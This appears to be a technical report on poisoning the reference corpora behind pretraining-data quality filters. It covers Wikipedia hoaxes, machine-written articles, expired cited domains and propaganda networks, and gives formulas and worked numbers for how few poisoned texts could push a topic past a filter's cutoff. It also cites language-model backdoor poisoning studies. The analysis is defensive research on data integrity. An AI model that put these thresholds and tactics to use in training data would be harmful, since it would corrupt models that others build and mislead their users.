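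On Chinese Wikipedia, a contributor called Zhemao invented large parts of medieval Russian history, including wars and a great silver mine. News reports in 2022 put the number of articles at more than 200. A Chinese novelist uncovered the hoax that year, after reading about the mine and failing to find it in Russian sources. The articles lasted partly because they were long and detailed, and cited references that most Chinese readers would have struggled to check. A defender who removes short or untidy articles from the reference corpus would have kept them.

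The Chinese case involved few articles relative to the size of the edition, so it probably had little effect on a filter. But an attacker who wanted to influence a filter could write in the same careful style.

A recent dispute about English Wikipedia shows how hard it can be to tell manipulation from an editorial choice. ERR News' *Estonian volunteers struggling to protect Wikipedia from Russian propaganda* reports journalist Ronald Liive's allegation that a single user altered nearly 600 biographies of prominent Estonians. The edits changed birthplaces from Estonia to "Estonian SSR, Soviet Union", which conflicts with Estonia's position that the Soviet occupation was illegal and the republic never ceased to exist. Liive calls this mass manipulation and says administrators banned Estonian volunteers who tried to undo the changes. Robert Treufeldt, who chairs Wikimedia Estonia, also sees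 Russian interests behind such edits, but he traces the wording to votes among Wikipedia editors. If so, the user was applying a rule that other editors had at least formally accepted.

The repeated wording is in the classifier's training data whatever the motive. With 600 altered articles out of 6.6 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about nine. That is close to the ten in the vandalism example, but it took far fewer edits because these edits stayed in place.

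Wikipedia's reputation as a well-guarded encyclopedia comes from its most visible articles, which make up a small part of a random sample. Moás and Lopes report that more than 80 percent of English articles have one of the two lowest grades, Stub or Start, and about 0.7 percent are marked Good or Featured. A developer who samples 100,000 articles at random should therefore expect roughly 700 that have gone through one of Wikipedia's formal quality reviews. Most of the rest will be short or incomplete, and fewer people probably watch them for bad edits.

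### Machine-written articles

Language models have made it easier to produce plausible articles in bulk. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) tested 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 with two detectors and flagged as many as 5 percent as containing significant machine-written content. The detectors' thresholds were set to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of articles from before March 2022, so most of the articles in the 5 percent probably did contain such content.

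More recent figures are higher. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports estimates from Ellia Lebleu, a founder of a volunteer project that removes AI-written text. A detector from the company Pangram flagged about 20 percent of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 or 16 percent in early 2026. The increase since 2024 is hard to measure because the detectors differ and the later figures include drafts, some of which never become articles. Lebleu thinks new rules could explain the recent fall, but so could models getting better at avoiding detection. Counts of new articles also leave out machine-written passages in old ones. *WETBench* (2025), a set of 101,940 human-written and machine-written texts in three languages, tests detectors on specific editing tasks that produce such passages.

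The largest communities have responded with bans. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that German-speaking editors voted 208 to 108 for a ban in February 2026, with exceptions for checked translations and for spelling and grammar. English Wikipedia followed in March. The bans seem to help, but editors enforce them after the text is published. Bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht* reports that one night in June 2026, an administrator on German Wikipedia deleted more than 150 articles in just over an hour. Many were by one user who had created 377 articles with ChatGPT within a few months and carried on after a partial block. Any monthly snapshot from that period could have included some of these articles.

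AI can now make Wikipedia edits as well as write the text for them. Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026) describes TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that opened an account in late February 2026 and made dozens of edits, including to articles on AI safety. Volunteers became suspicious and questioned the agent, which replied that it was an AI, and they blocked it indefinitely. An attacker's agent would presumably not admit to being an AI.

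Most of this material isn't reference poisoning, because the people who added it wanted articles on Wikipedia and had no interest in filters. It could still change what a classifier learns. Suppose that articles from the past year make up 3 percent of a snapshot and 15 percent of those are machine-written. Then about 450 examples in a random sample of 100,000 would be machine-written text labelled as good. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is far larger than in the vandalism example. The machine-written articles cover many subjects, so they are unlikely to make the classifier favour any one topic. Any effect would more likely be higher scores for crawl pages with the same stock phrases and structure. The articles also make a deliberate campaign harder to notice, because another few hundred smooth new articles no longer look unusual.

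### Outside pages that articles cite

Cited pages can change owners as well as wording. People rent domain names (website addresses) for limited periods. If the owner stops paying, anyone can take the name, and old links then lead to whatever the new owner publishes.

The best measurements of this come from image datasets. LAION-400M lists about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues looked up the sites' domain names in May and August 2022 and counted a name as expired if every lookup failed. Expired domains had hosted 0.71 percent of the images. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have bought the expired names that hosted the most images per dollar and gained control of 0.01 percent of the dataset, about 40,000 images.

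The problem was worse in older datasets. In a collection of face images from 2010, 6.48 percent were on expired domains. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and even on its release day, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than 1,000 dollars.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error instead of an image. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none.

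These results apply to cited web pages only by analogy. Anyone who downloads LAION-400M fetches the images afresh, so a person who buys a domain years after the dataset's release can still affect the downloaded data. A developer who uses cited pages may take their text from an existing crawl, which later changes of ownership can't affect. The danger is limited to domains that had already changed owners when the crawler visited, and to pipelines that download the pages again.

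The sites also differ in kind. LAION-400M's images came from all over the web with little checking, whereas Wikipedia's editors choose their sources and often prefer established publishers, who are less likely to let a domain lapse. But many citations are old. Volunteers and automated tools add archived copies beside dead links, but the original address usually stays in the article, and a program that collects links may pick it up. So the share of cited pages that an attacker could buy control of for 60 dollars could be higher or lower than 0.01 percent. A developer can measure it by checking which domains cited in the snapshot had expired or changed owner before the crawl.

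An attacker can also publish a page first and then get it cited in Wikipedia. *Exposing Pravda*, a 2025 report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is about a pro-Kremlin network of news-style sites whose pages have been cited in Wikipedia articles. In the opinion column *Hot Type*, Cuda quotes the report's warning that Russia is feeding chatbots manipulated content. A link alone doesn't prove coordination, because an ordinary editor may have found the page through a search and cited it in good faith. But if a filter's recipe draws its positive examples from cited pages, the page becomes a candidate either way. One network's links would be a tiny share of the many millions in English Wikipedia, but could be a larger share in a small edition.

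Some operators plan to build their own reference works. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, include plans for Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence search results and chatbots. If the sites copy Wikipedia's style well, their pages may pass an unaltered filter more easily, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that restyling a page this way tends to raise its score. That would be filter evasion, but it would become reference poisoning if Wikipedia's editors cited the sites and a developer then used the cited pages as positive examples.

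## Estimating how far bad examples can move the filter

An attacker must get a text into the reference corpus, and that text must then change how the classifier scores pages that other people wrote. A defender can calculate a worst case by assuming an ideal classifier, one that learns everything it could from its training examples. Real classifiers usually shift less in response to bad examples, for reasons that depend on their design.

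### The worst case

Let p_ref(x) be the share of the reference corpus made up of texts of some kind x, and p_crawl(x) the share of the crawl made up of the same kind. The density ratio is

r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x)

According to Nait Saada and colleagues, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives a page a score of r / (1 + r), where r is this ratio. The score rises with the ratio, so the filter keeps every page whose ratio reaches a cutoff, τ, which the developer sets so that a fraction *k* of the crawl passes.

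Suppose an attacker controls a share ε of the positives, and let q(x) be the share of the attacker's texts that are of kind x. That kind now makes up (1 − ε) p_ref(x) + ε q(x) of the reference corpus. Dividing by p_crawl(x) gives the new ratio:

r′(x) = (1 − ε) r(x) + ε q(x) / p_crawl(x)

The first term is the old ratio, slightly reduced because the attacker's texts have displaced some clean ones. The second term, the attacker's gain, has the crawl share in its denominator, so a small ε can greatly raise the ratio for a kind of text that is rare in the crawl.

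Whether the gain is large enough depends on how high τ can be. The average of r over all crawl pages is 1, because multiplying each ratio by p_crawl(x) gives back p_ref(x), and the shares of the reference corpus add up to 1. The kept pages are a fraction *k* of the crawl and each has a ratio of at least τ, so they contribute at least k × τ to that average. The other pages can't contribute less than zero. So k × τ is at most 1, and

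τ ≤ 1 / k

With a keep fraction of 10 percent, the cutoff can't be higher than 10. This limit still holds if the developer recalculates the cutoff after an attack, because the shares of the altered reference corpus also add up to 1.

### A topic promoted by 200 texts

Here is an example with invented numbers. A topic makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl and 0.001 percent of the clean reference corpus, so its ratio is 0.1. The reference corpus has 200,000 texts, as in the DCLM recipe, and an attacker replaces 200 of them with texts on the topic. That makes ε 0.1 percent, and the new ratio is

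r′ = 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 / 0.0001 ≈ 10.1

This is above any possible cutoff when the filter keeps 10 percent of the crawl, so every page on the topic passes. The topic then makes up 0.1 percent of the filtered text, ten times its share of the crawl. A filtered set of a billion pages would include a million on this topic.

Counting training examples gives the same result. Among 200,000 random negatives, about 20 are on the topic. The clean positives include about 2 such texts and the altered positives include about 202, so the ratio of positives to negatives on the topic rises from 2/20 to 202/20.

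The calculation assumes that all pages on the topic have the same ratio. But those pages include shop listings, forum threads and journal abstracts, which share a subject but little phrasing. If the attacker's 200 texts all read like abstracts, journal abstracts could gain far more than the average while forum threads gain little.

The estimate also assumes that the negatives are clean and drawn at random from the crawl, but some developers choose them differently. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* describes taking "hard" negatives from pages that a preliminary classifier scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. If all of the topic's pages fall in that band, the topic is four times as common among the negatives as in the crawl, and its ratio of 10.1 drops to about 2.5. But if the developer trained the preliminary classifier on the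 same poisoned positives, the topic's pages may all score above the 75th percentile. None of them would then serve as negatives, and the second classifier would have no negatives on the topic to offset the attacker's texts.

The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier can isolate the topic. After training on 200 examples, it has to raise the score of every page on the subject and no others. A very flexible classifier might memorise those 200 texts without scoring other pages on the topic any higher. A very rigid one can't raise scores for the topic without also raising them for a lot of similar text, and the rest of the training data counteracts that.

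### Broad and narrow topics

If all the attacker's texts are on one topic with crawl share π, their gain is ε/π. To lift the topic from its clean ratio r to the cutoff, the attacker needs a contamination rate of about

ε ≈ π × (τ − r)

so the number of texts grows in proportion to the size of the topic. The table applies this to 200,000 positives and a clean ratio of 0.1, with one column for the highest possible cutoff at a keep fraction of 10 percent and one for a much lower cutoff.

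| Topic's share of the crawl | Texts needed at a cutoff of 10 | Texts needed at a cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 percent | 198 | 18 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,980 | 180 |
| 1 percent | about 19,800 | about 1,800 |

An attacker who wanted to promote health pages in general would need to control a noticeable part of the reference corpus. Promoting pages about a single supplement would take far fewer texts. Broad topics are harder to promote because the negative examples already include many pages on them, which the attacker has to outnumber.

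The top row is less reliable than the others because a topic with a crawl share of 0.001 percent has only about two pages among 200,000 random negatives, and sometimes none by chance. What the classifier learns about the topic then depends on a handful of texts and on the training settings.

At the highest possible cutoff, the topic's share of the filtered text is about the same as the attacker's share of the positives (0.1 percent in the example). At lower cutoffs, the topic's share of the filtered text is larger than the attacker's share of the positives.

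### Where real cutoffs fall

The cutoff reaches 1/k only if the reference corpus evenly covers exactly the fraction of the crawl that the filter keeps and has nothing in common with the rest. Real cutoffs are probably well below that. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how pretraining filters treat web pages where people and organisations describe themselves, found that regression-based quality classifiers tend to give most Common Crawl pages low scores, so the top 10 percent can begin at quite a low score.

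A defender who knows the cutoff score, *c*, can convert it to a ratio, *c* / (1 − *c*), if the classifier had equal numbers of positives and negatives. If the numbers are unequal, the defender multiplies this ratio by the number of negatives per positive. The cutoff score is sometimes public. In *what is the numerical fasttext threshold of quality filtration*, a thread on the DCLM dataset's discussion page, divonysus asked for the number behind "top 10%", and the dataset's maintainers pointed to a configuration file.

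*OBELICS* (2023), which describes a dataset of web pages with text and images, uses a classifier to separate Wikipedia and OpenWebText from Common Crawl. A page passes if its probability of belonging with the curated texts is at least 0.5. With balanced training examples, that cutoff corresponds to a ratio of 1, so the 0.01 percent topic would need 18 poisoned texts in 200,000.

The cutoff of 0.018 that Gowtham and colleagues give for the DCLM classifier converts to a ratio of about 0.018, more than 500 times lower than the ceiling of 10. If the cutoff is taken literally, the example topic would pass without any poisoned texts, and a topic of the same size with a clean ratio of 0.005 would need about a quarter of one. These results aren't believable, probably because fastText's scores aren't true probabilities. Before using a raw cutoff in the formula, a defender should check it on texts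 held back from training. If the scores were true probabilities, about 1.8 percent of the texts scoring near 0.018 in a balanced set would be positives. If the actual share is very different, the defender should use it in place of the score.

Some filters have no cutoff, such as the GPT-3 filter in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which used a random draw instead. Under the ideal-classifier assumption, 200 poisoned texts would raise the example topic's keep rate from 0.3 percent to 46 percent. Only 20 poisoned texts, a contamination rate of 0.01 percent, would raise it tenfold to 3 percent. The same 20 texts would have had no effect under a hard cutoff of 10.

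An attacker could also gain by moving pages up a single quality tier if tiers have different training weights. Reflection AI weights fine-grained tiers this way, and notes that its classifier therefore has to rank pages reliably over the whole range of scores.

*Olmo 3* ranks pages within each of its 24 topics, which changes the ceiling on the cutoff. The average ratio within a topic is the topic's share of the positives divided by its share of the crawl, rather than 1. A topic with 4 percent of the crawl and 1 percent of the positives has an average ratio of 0.25, so the cutoff for its top 5 percent of pages can't be much above 0.25 / 0.05, or 5. Pushing a subject with 0.01 percent of the crawl into that top tier would take roughly 100 poisoned texts in 200,000. If the topic had 16 percent of the positives instead, it could take as many as 1,700. Subjects may therefore be easier to promote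 when the reference corpus barely covers their topic.

### Why fastText moves less

The earlier formula for fastText averages one learned number per word or word pair. The actual classifier turns each word into a vector and passes the average of those vectors through a further layer. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that a two-class classifier without that layer can give identical results, so the formula is exact for words. They left word pairs out of their analysis, but a pair enters the average just as a word does.

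Averaging limits how much a single phrase can change a page's score. A 500-word page has 499 adjacent word pairs, so one pair supplies one of the 999 numbers being averaged. Suppose the page scores 0.009 and the cutoff is 0.018. To pass, its average must rise by about 0.7. If only that pair's number changes, it must rise by about 700. By comparison, a page that scores 0.99 has an average of only about 4.6.

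The attacker has a better chance if the poisoning affects more of the page. If 5 percent of the page's words and pairs are specific to the topic, each of their numbers has to rise by 14, which still seems a lot. If a style affects 30 percent of the words and pairs, a rise of 2.3 each is enough. A writing style that runs through the whole page is therefore a more plausible target for poisoning than a brand name or a slogan. Short pages are also easier to move, because each word makes up a larger part of the average.

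Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on short passages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, although they studied poisoned training text and did not alter the classifier. They replaced comments on web pages with passages averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through filters that included Olmo 3's fastText classifier. The replacements did not significantly affect whether pages passed the filters. The researchers weren't trying to raise the scores, so the test only suggests that the rest of the page usually decides the outcome.

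Averaging weakens the attack during training as well. In the simplified version with one number per word or pair, a training step on a positive example x changes the average for another page y, the number that goes into σ, by

η × (1 − s(x)) × v(x)·v(y)

Here η is the step size, s(x) is the example's current score, and v lists the share of a text that each word or word pair makes up. The last term, v(x)·v(y), multiplies the two texts' shares for each word or pair and adds up the results, so it measures how much their wording overlaps. If two 500-word texts have only one pair in common and each uses it once, the overlap is about one in a million. If they have 100 words and pairs in common, each making up 0.3 percent of both texts, the overlap is 900 times larger. The formula is only a guide because real fastText trains its word vectors and final layer together, which adds a second effect through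 the similarity of those vectors.

Common words give an attacker little, even though they create most of the overlap between any two texts. The other 199,800 positives and the 200,000 negatives use the same words, so training on them quickly corrects any change. An attacker can most easily shift the numbers for words and word pairs that are rare in the rest of the training data. The factor 1 − s(x) also favors unusual examples, because it is close to zero for a text that the classifier already rates as good. The examples with the most influence therefore tend to look unlike the rest of the reference corpus, and a defender can look for poisoned texts among them.

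fastText also has trouble separating two sides of an argument. Pages for and against a supplement both use its name and the vocabulary of doses and trials. Enthusiastic reference texts would raise the critics' pages too, except where the wording differs. The attacker's favoured side might still gain a little, but the topic as a whole would gain more.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes another source of spillover. To save memory, fastText assigns word pairs to a fixed number of bins (10 million in the paper's experiments with pairs), and all the pairs in a bin share one vector. Poisoning one pair therefore also changes the scores of pages that use unrelated pairs from the same bin, though the effect on any one page should be tiny.

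Their training method also determines how a defender should count contamination. It divides each text's word counts by the text's length and gives every text equal weight, so a poisoned 50-word answer counts as much as a 5,000-word article. But a sentence added to a long article should count for much less than a whole poisoned text, because it is only a small part of the article.

### Classifiers that use embeddings

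An embedding classifier scores each page from its embedding instead of its word counts. The training formula above still works for a linear classifier if v is the embedding. A poisoned text then raises the scores of pages that are close to it in meaning, even if they use different words. The effect of a few poisoned examples therefore spreads to the rest of a topic more easily than with fastText, but it is harder to target one brand name.

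The filter's ability to isolate a topic depends partly on its size. Nait Saada and colleagues turn each page into 384 numbers and train a linear classifier with 385 learned numbers. With so few, the classifier can't raise the scores of pages on a small topic without also changing the scores of many unrelated pages. They also limit the size of the learned numbers (regularization) and choose the limit that gives the best accuracy on held-out texts. In a balanced held-out set with the same proportion of poisoned texts as the example, classifying all the poisoned texts correctly would add at most 0.05 percentage points to accuracy, so those texts would hardly affect the choice of limit.

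*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* uses a neural network that takes 768 numbers per page and has a layer of 256 units. It has about 197,000 parameters to learn and can bend its boundary around a group of similar texts, so it is probably closer to the worst case. The paper trains it on several languages together, using an encoder that places translations near each other. Poisoned examples in a language with few editors might therefore raise the scores of pages on the same subject in another language, though nobody seems to have tested this.

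Developers have good reason to look for alternatives to DCLM's fastText classifier. In Reflection AI's comparison, the company's own classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency on general web text. The comparison doesn't show whether the newer classifier is easier or harder to poison, so anyone who switches should redo the estimate.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter compares a page only with the reference texts, so how common the topic is in the crawl doesn't affect the page's perplexity, and the 1/k ceiling doesn't apply. The contamination rate also has to be a share of words rather than texts, because the language model trains on every word and a long article therefore influences it more than a short one.

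The worst case is severe. An ideal language model trained on the altered corpus gives a page x a probability of at least ε Q(x), where Q(x) is the probability from a model that knows only the attacker's kind of text. Taking logarithms and dividing by the page's length of n tokens gives

surprise per token ≤ surprise per token under Q + ln(1/ε) / n

For an ε of 0.1 percent and a page of 500 tokens, the last term is about 0.014, so the page's perplexity would be at most 1.4 percent higher than if the attacker had written the entire reference corpus. The difference is small because an ideal model identifies the kind of text within a few sentences and predicts the rest accordingly.

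The models in *CCNet* can't do this because they are Kneser-Ney models, which estimate each word's probability from only the few words before it, using counts of short word sequences. Poisoned text therefore helps a page only where the page repeats its sequences. If one phrase in a 500-token page becomes easier to predict and the total surprise falls by 9, perplexity drops by 1.8 percent. If 30 percent of the tokens each become less surprising by 1, it drops by about 26 percent. As with fastText, a style that runs through the page changes the score much more than a single phrase does.

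Since *CCNet* sorts pages only into thirds, a drop of 1.8 percent matters only for pages very close to a boundary. A broad topic is still harder to attack, because it uses more word sequences and the attacker has to supply examples of them all. But for a phrase that never occurs in the clean reference corpus, even a few poisoned texts could make a difference, since the model has no competing counts.

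### From the reference corpus back to its source

These calculations start with the attacker's share of the positives, but an attacker usually controls part of a source that the developer samples from. Random sampling doesn't lower the expected contamination rate. If the attacker controls 0.1 percent of the texts in a source, they will control 0.1 percent of a random sample on average, whether it has 1,000 texts or a million.

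The number of texts the attacker must control depends on the size of the source. If the reference corpus comes entirely from English Wikipedia, which has 6.6 million articles, the attacker needs about 6,600 articles to control 0.1 percent of it. If the attacker relies on brief edits and 6.5 percent of them get into the snapshot, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, the attacker must make about 100,000 edits. The ELI5 set that Nait Saada and colleagues used has 325,000 texts, so 325 would be enough. They also tested a reference corpus made of the 2,250 questions in ARC-Easy, a science exam, for which two or three would be enough. If a source supplies only half the positive examples, as ELI5 presumably does in DCLM, the attacker needs twice the share of that source.

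The number of poisoned texts in a sample varies by chance. An attacker who expects 200 will usually get between about 170 and 230, while one who expects 2 will get none about 14 percent of the time. A defender who checks a random sample of the reference corpus can also miss poisoned texts by chance, so the size of the audit matters, as a later section explains.

Repeating examples reduces the number of poisoned texts an attacker needs. The cross-lingual pipeline repeats texts up to three times when a language has too few positive examples. Contaminating 0.1 percent of 100,000 examples normally takes 100 poisoned texts. In a language with only about 33,000 distinct texts, each used three times, 33 are enough.

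## What experiments show about changed reference data

The calculations suggest that altering 200 texts among 200,000 positives could make a filter keep every page on a small topic it had mostly rejected. An experiment could test this directly by altering a known share of a text filter's positive examples, retraining the classifier, and scoring the same crawl pages before and after. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment for a filter that selects pretraining text.

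The test should take little compute. fastText trains and scores quickly, and a researcher can measure a topic's keep rate without training a language model. To see the effect on a model as well, the researcher would need only the smallest of DCLM's five standard scales, which trains a 412-million-parameter model in 26 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. So the lack of published results probably has more to do with what researchers have been studying than with technical difficulty, and some developers may have run the test privately.

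Most work on poisoned pretraining data alters the documents a model learns from and leaves the filter unchanged. The closest work, by Graf and colleagues, follows planted comments through Olmo 3's filters. They estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random crawl page has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set. Only 3.4 percent of pages had comments, and the rule-based and language filters removed most of those. The quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the remaining pages. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that one of Nvidia's quality classifiers rated every piece of its specially crafted poison as low quality. Both studies test how well unaltered filters block poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also puts its poison in the training documents.

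*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a result that is easy to misapply to quality filters. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, hardly depends on the size of the training set. Graf and colleagues put that number at 250. But an attacker planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that clean text never contains. An attacker who wants to change how a filter treats a topic usually has to outweigh negative examples that already include the topic, and a larger training set has more of them.

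### Replacing the whole reference corpus

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference corpus matters. They trained fastText classifiers on four different sets of positive examples, each time using random pages from the same web dataset as negatives. They kept the 10 percent of pages that each classifier scored highest, then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens from each filtered set. They evaluated the models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

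| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU | Average of all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Approximate GPT-3 mix (Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books) | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

The best and worst references are 6.3 CORE points apart. For comparison, keeping 20 percent of pages instead of 10 with the best reference cost 2.3 points. (The MMLU scores are too close to the 25 percent expected from guessing to add much.)

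A poor choice of reference can cancel the benefit of the filter. At the same scale, a model trained on RefinedWeb, a web dataset built with rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 36.9. That is higher than the scores of the models trained on data filtered with Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 as the reference. The comparison is only approximate because the classifiers filtered Li and colleagues' reproduction of RefinedWeb, not the original.

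Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so small gaps, such as the one point between Wikipedia and OpenWebText2, may be chance. Other settings also affect the scores. Their final dataset, with the same positives and keep fraction but a different deduplication method, gave 44.1 at the same model size and about the same number of tokens.

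These experiments show that replacing the whole reference corpus matters, but not what happens when only a thousandth of it is replaced. There is no good reason to expect the effect to scale linearly with the amount replaced. The GPT-3 mix scored higher than either Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 alone, perhaps because of the books, so the results for separate sources don't predict the result for a mixture. If the effect did scale linearly between the best and worst results, 0.1 percent contamination would lower the score by 0.006 CORE points, far too little to notice.

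CORE also can't show which pages passed the filter, but *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, has some evidence on this. The models' developers wanted to know why one model's training data contained more leaked benchmark questions than its predecessor's. They placed benchmark questions in a large web corpus and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. They argue from the results that DCLM's classifier would raise the share of leaked questions, which they connect to its positive examples from OpenHermes and ELI5. That seems plausible, since a test question followed by its answer is formatted much like those examples. If they are right, the reference corpus led the classifier to favor a narrow kind of page that nobody meant to promote.

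The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference corpus, because the four classifiers also differ in design. There is also some contrary evidence. Li and colleagues found that DCLM's dataset overlapped with benchmark questions about as much as other strong datasets did, and that removing the detected overlaps with MMLU did not lower the model's score. Both findings could be true if the classifier favours leaked questions but the crawl contains few of them.

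*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the DCLM setup and looked at pages with extreme scores. Many pages that the classifier gave a 0 percent chance of being high quality were well written and informative, while some that it gave 100 percent were meaningless strings. The paper attributes these high scores to the strings' superficial resemblance to symbolic content, which the classifier has learned to favour. These are selected cases, so they can't show how often the classifier makes such errors. But they make it plausible that a surface feature of the positive training examples could raise the scores of pages that share nothing else with them.

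### Mixing unfiltered data into the examples

One experiment on images changes the examples gradually. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) studied filters built on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The filter scores each image-caption pair by how well the two match and keeps the pairs with high scores.

In one experiment, researchers started with 10 million image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a curated dataset, and replaced a growing share with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They trained a filter on each mixture, used it to filter a separate pool of 128 million pairs, and trained a new model on the pairs that remained. They tested both the filters and the new models on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark.

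As the share of unfiltered data grew, the filters' accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily. The new models' accuracy fell at once, with "even a small portion" of unfiltered data, and the filtered pool was then only slightly better than an unfiltered one. In the paper's other results, a model trained on this pool reached 17.6 percent on ImageNet without a filter and 28.9 percent with a CLIP filter trained on clean Conceptual 12M data. A small amount of contamination therefore removed most of a gain of about 11 points.

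A small portion of 10 million pairs can still be a lot of data, so this result may be less alarming for text filters than it looks. One percent would be 100,000 pairs, whereas the example attack on a text filter changed 200 texts, or 0.1 percent.

The contamination was also random. For an ideal quality classifier, that makes a big difference. If the bad examples are ordinary crawl pages, each kind of text is as common among them as in the crawl, and the formula for the new density ratio reduces to

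r′(x) = (1 − ε) r(x) + ε

With 10 percent contamination, a ratio of 10 falls to 9.1 and a ratio of 0.1 rises to 0.19. The ratios move closer together, but the pages stay in the same order, so a filter that keeps a fixed top share would keep the same pages. The noise would cause a real classifier to make more mistakes, and a filter with a fixed score threshold might keep a different number of pages. A targeted change of the same size, however, raises the ratios for one kind of text and slightly lowers the rest, which changes the order.

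CLIP filters don't have this protection because they learn what a matching pair looks like from good examples alone, with no ordinary crawl examples to offset the many mismatched captions in unfiltered web data. Perplexity filters have no negative examples either, so the result from *Data Filtering Networks* probably applies better to them than to DCLM's classifier.

Fang and colleagues also trained image classifiers to separate good examples from Common Crawl, much as DCLM's classifier separates good text from ordinary pages. They tried two designs, each with two sets of positives. Using ImageNet's images as positives gave models with 24.2 and 26.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 20.3 and 21.8 percent with Conceptual 12M. ImageNet has an advantage on its own test, but it also did better on an average of 38 tasks, so replacing the whole reference set matters for images too. However,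 the paper reports the gradual contamination test only for CLIP filters, not for these classifiers, where the results would be most useful to a text developer.

### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

In that experiment, the filter's own accuracy declined slowly while its filtering performance dropped suddenly, so monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the drop. Fang and colleagues also compared existing CLIP models and found no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and usefulness as a filter. A model with ImageNet performance 30 percent below that of OpenAI's CLIP models could filter just as well.

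This may not be surprising, since recognising objects is a different task from choosing training data. Text classifiers are usually measured by the share of held-out texts they correctly identify as reference or crawl text. This measure is closer to the filter's real task, but it would still fail to detect a targeted attack.

If a poisoned classifier wrongly accepts every page on a topic that makes up 0.01 percent of the crawl, its accuracy on a balanced test set falls by 0.005 percentage points, or one error in 20,000 texts. If the developer drew the test set from the same altered reference corpus, the classifier could also gain up to 0.05 points by getting the poisoned texts in it right. That gain could outweigh the loss, so the attack could raise measured accuracy.

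Accuracy can be misleading even without an attack. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three fastText quality classifiers for Arabic. On one set of crawl text, two of them had high accuracy but an F1 score of 0, meaning they correctly identified no good pages. (F1 combines the share of good pages found with the share of accepted pages that are good.) A classifier that rejects every page can get these scores when nearly all the test pages are bad. The developers then used a balanced set of 52 labelled examples, which corrects that problem but is far too small to reveal a change in one narrow topic.

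Other checks that take little compute can be informative. Reflection AI measured how well several classifiers agreed with quality judgments, then trained models on text that each classifier had sorted into tiers. Both methods ranked the classifiers in the same order. This is useful evidence for choosing among classifiers with sound training data, but the company does not describe testing a classifier trained on poisoned data.

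*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), a paper on a filtered web dataset, reports that developers struggle to judge hand-picked reference examples before training the classifier. They rely heavily on how well language models perform after training on the filtered text. That test should catch a reference corpus that is bad throughout, but probably not one in which a single topic's share has risen slightly.

A better way to measure the problem is to report a quality filter's keep rate for the targeted topic separately from its keep rates for other topics. Research on attacks against particular groups of inputs makes a similar distinction. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) separates damage to the targeted group from collateral damage to everything else. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes an attacker who wants a model to fail on one group while its predictions elsewhere stay the same.

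### Which bad examples count most

Nait Saada and colleagues give the best evidence on which reference texts influence a filter. They trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered crawl text, varying the reference corpus and the fraction of text kept. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, the science exam. If the filter works by selecting text like the reference corpus, the models should also have become better at predicting that corpus.

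For most reference corpora, stricter filtering improved how well models predicted the reference texts only up to a point, and then made it worse. With OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, or KnowledgePile, a set of web documents chosen for their factual content, very strict filtering produced models that predicted those texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The exception was ARC-Easy, where stricter filtering helped throughout.

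The classifier ranks pages by density ratio, so it gives most weight to reference texts that are unlike the crawl. To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring group, which was unlike the crawl, and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring group, which looked like ordinary web text.

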